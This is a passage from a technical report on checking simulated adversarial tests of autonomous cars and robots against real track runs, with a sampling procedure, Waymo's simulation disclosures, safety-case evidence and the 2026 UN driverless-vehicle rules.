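| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The paper combines the last two rows and reports 93.3% agreement for safe scenarios (14 of 15 runs).

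The search found real faults. In one run the car braked, crept forward while the pedestrian dummy paused, and hit it, because Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo's planner kept switching between giving way and going first. The exact agreement rates are less certain, because five failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 91%, even if repeated runs of the same scenario count as independent.

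The 93.3% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the simulator rated roughly 1,268 of the 1,294 scenarios safe and only 26 unsafe. If the track results applied to all of them, about 16 of the unsafe scenarios and 85 of the safe ones would be unsafe in reality, so most of the real failures would be in scenarios that the simulator had passed. The true number is probably much lower than 85, since the one unexpected failure came from a scenario chosen for being close to unsafe ones. But five runs of clearly safe scenarios without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

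Track runs also varied a great deal. In five runs of one scenario, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate such timing errors from errors in the simulator, the researchers ran simulations using the actual timings from several track recordings. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Repeated simulations with identical settings also varied, but less than the track runs.

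Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs. A blue team can't repeat thousands of simulated scenarios at that pace, so it has to choose a small sample.

### Both errors on one small car

A newer experiment shows both errors on the same vehicle. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used two driving systems to drive a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles. One was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other used lidar to locate obstacles and a conventional planner to avoid them.

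The researchers ran matching tests in four ways. Besides full simulation and fully real driving, they tried a real car that received simulated sensor data, and *mixed reality*, in which a computer adds virtual objects to the real car's own camera images and lidar readings. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track:

| System and track | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
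|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The first row is a false alarm in every run. The camera network was trained on real images, so it may have performed poorly on simulated ones. The other two rows show false confidence. To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the car then completed all eight real runs. The fault was therefore in obstacle detection, and the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden it.

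Mixed reality matched the real failure count here and in the three other combinations of system and track, where nothing failed. It is also safe, because hitting a virtual obstacle can't damage the car. Feng and colleagues similarly drove a real car among simulated traffic. The evidence comes from a few dozen runs of a model car indoors, so it does not establish how well mixed reality works in rain or at motorway speed. Mixed reality also needs a real vehicle and runs no faster than real time, so it makes sense to search in a simulator and repeat a sample of the results in mixed reality.

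### Choosing and testing a sample

These experiments suggest a procedure that a blue team could use for a car, an arm or a walking robot:

1. Freeze the controller, and write down what will count as a failure on the real machine.
2. Divide the simulated scenarios into failures, narrow passes and clear passes. Draw some at random from each group, and make sure that the failures include several kinds.
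3. Make each scenario harmless to reproduce, with a foam car, a blunt plastic knife, a safety harness for a walking robot or virtual obstacles.
4. Run each scenario several times and record how everything actually moved.
5. Simulate the recorded movements again. If the verdicts now agree, the original difference came from imperfect reproduction. If they still differ, the simulator or its sensor data is the more likely cause.
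6. Report the agreement for each group separately, with the number of runs.

A single overall agreement rate can be high even when the simulator misses every real crash, which is the error that matters most. If 2% of scenarios end in a crash in reality, a simulator that never shows a crash still matches reality in 98% of them.

For clear passes, a team needs 59 independent runs without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of simulated passes would fail in reality. At the pace of the Fremont tests, those runs would take more than a full day on the track after the equipment is ready. The team can also check the simulator against real incidents by recreating every crash and near miss from the road. If the simulated car passes any of them, that suggests the simulator is missing something.

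Robot arms are cheaper to check, and RoboART included more than 500 real trials. On a real arm, the success rates of Goel and colleagues' plug-inserting policies were all within 12 percentage points of their rates in simulation.

Results for legged robots are harder to check on real machines because an attack may depend on exact timing. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for sequences of small disturbances that make a four-legged robot's learned controller fail. They found that even state-of-the-art controllers, which had seemed robust to noise and shoves, could fail badly under a well-chosen sequence. A person pulling on a rope can't time each disturbance to when the robot is least stable, as a simulator can.

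This limits what we can conclude from the hardware tests of Nguyen and colleagues' gameplay filter. The filter withstood most pulls on a real robot, but the learned opponent that nearly always defeated it did so only in simulation. A motor-driven cable could replay that opponent's forces on a real robot in a harness. Attacks on sensor readings would be easier to reproduce, because software can feed the false readings to the real robot at the right moment.

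### What developers disclose

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, says it uses simulation to practise difficult scenarios before its cars meet them. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on the road and billions in simulation. It also introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated camera and lidar data. One example starts with a recording of a vehicle driving the wrong way, then switches to generated images as the Waymo car evades it. Generated images are useful because the recording no longer matches the car's view once the car takes a different path. They need the same checks against reality as any other simulated sensor data.

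In June, Waymo (2026) introduced Reference Driver (ReD), a virtual human driver developed with TU Delft. Waymo compares its cars' ability to avoid crashes with ReD's. An earlier model, NIEON, estimated when an attentive human would react to a threat. ReD also models what the human would do. As a situation develops, it updates its estimates about other road users, allows for uncertainty about their intentions, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It runs without hand-written rules or human labelling, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

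A model like this could also help a blue team decide which failures to repair, although Waymo does not describe that use. AlignADV's expert driver has access to every other vehicle's future path, but ReD has to act under uncertainty, as a real driver does. If ReD avoids a crash and the tested car does not, the car has a fault worth fixing. If both crash, a machine that reacts faster than a person may still be able to avoid the crash. ReD can also model a driver who anticipates danger and avoids getting into a conflict, which would help identify mistakes such as approaching a row of parked vans too fast.

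Other researchers can test how closely ReD resembles careful human drivers, because *Nature Communications* published the research and Waymo offers the research code under a non-commercial licence. The ReD announcement includes no results for Waymo's own cars, no pass mark for releasing new software, and no account of how failures are used in further training. Readers therefore can't tell from it how often a Waymo car does worse than ReD, or whether such a result has ever delayed a release.

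Google DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Waymo, disclosed more useful evidence in its Veo study. It published both simulated and real success rates for ordinary robot tasks, so readers can judge the simulator, but it did not report how often the simulated and real results agreed on safety failures.

### What the record supports in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Developers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the evidence for it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes the notation as widely used for automated driving, including with UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products.

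The record of a red-team/blue-team game supports some claims much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence from the game | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer searched hard for failures at junctions | Methods, budgets, coverage and every failure found, including unrepaired ones | A search by somebody else for kinds of failure that the developer missed |
| The car now avoids a particular crash | Old and new controllers compared on that crash and on fresh variations | Real runs of a sample |
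| The repair did not make ordinary driving worse | Both controllers compared in the same nominal scenarios | Monitoring on the road |
| The car crashes less than once in a million miles | Only runs weighted by how often each scenario really occurs | Traffic data for the weights, and agreement rates between simulator and reality |

The game supports the second claim best, because that claim is narrow and a single new crash could refute it. A developer who kept records of only the repaired failures would make every claim look stronger than it is, so an assessor should ask for the full log.

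*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable safety arguments for cars that follow spoken or written instructions. The developer argues that the car rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones, then breaks both claims down by hazard until each part has concrete evidence. Red-teaming with instructions, as Karnik and colleagues do, could supply evidence for both claims because it tests harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

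The evidence also applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) warns that software updates change a vehicle's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track. Every round of the game updates the controller, so the safety case needs new runs after each round.

### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. The UN notified governments of it on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will take effect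 six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. The other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, lets each country decide how much to put into its own law.

Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, found no numerical performance thresholds in the draft. The draft did require that a car's driving not cause collisions and that the car try to reduce the severity of any it can't avoid. Unsolvable scenarios are therefore still useful in testing, even if a blue team leaves them out of training.

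A manufacturer could use an adversarial search to meet several requirements of Regulation 185, though the regulation does not appear to require one. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer must explain how it generates scenarios and show that they cover "the appropriate nominal, critical, and failure situations". A critical situation is one that needs prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, which is what most red teams look for. "Failure" here means a fault in the vehicle, such as a broken sensor. The manufacturer must also use suitable techniques to explore the range of possible scenarios, and set measures and targets for coverage. A red team would be a suitable technique, but testing a systematic grid of speeds and distances might be too.

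Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further than the text it quotes when it says that miles driven are not evidence. That text lists real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence, alongside simulation and track tests, and assessors have to judge their combined coverage.

The rules call for independence mainly in checking the manufacturer's work, and the manufacturer can design and run most of the tests itself. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external, and says that authorities may demand demonstrations or more tests. The authorities would also judge whether the simulation is credible.

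Proposals under discussion in the spring addressed how far assessors should look beyond the manufacturer's scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, that would let an assessor name situations missing from the evidence and request more tests. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an SAE proposal under which assessors would run their own confirmatory tests to check whether the manufacturer's results are accurate. A European Commission proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors run confirmatory tests in simulation and choose scenarios outside the conditions for which the system was designed.

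Repeating the manufacturer's scenarios can expose false or careless results, but it can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody at the company thought to look for. An assessor could find some of these with its own red team, which would act as a held-out adversary by searching against the frozen controller and keeping its attacks secret until the search ended. None of the provisions or proposals described here requires assessors to do this.

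Other road-vehicle rules are less demanding or narrower in scope. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes ISO 34502 as guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during product development. The standard applies to limited-access highways, so it would not cover Fremont and colleagues' pedestrian scenario at a city junction. The EU amended its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026. Their introductory text on EUR-Lex calls for evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, and for criteria to judge simulation results.

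In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that do not explicitly address driverless systems. The states govern how those vehicles operate. The federal regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new version may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

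Neural networks that drive directly from sensor data may need further rules. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group study these networks, because it is hard to reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. A red team's log could help engineers reproduce the behaviour if it stored the random seeds and software version for every run. Tracing the cause would still be hard, because engineers can't test detection and planning separately in a single network.

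The UN rules apply only to road vehicles. Industrial and personal-care robots have separate standards, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13482. A home robot's developer could still use the safety-case format, with claims such as "the arm does not touch a person's hand while picking up a block". This claim is easier to check than a car's fatal-crash rate, because a team can repeat the scene hundreds of times with a rubber hand.
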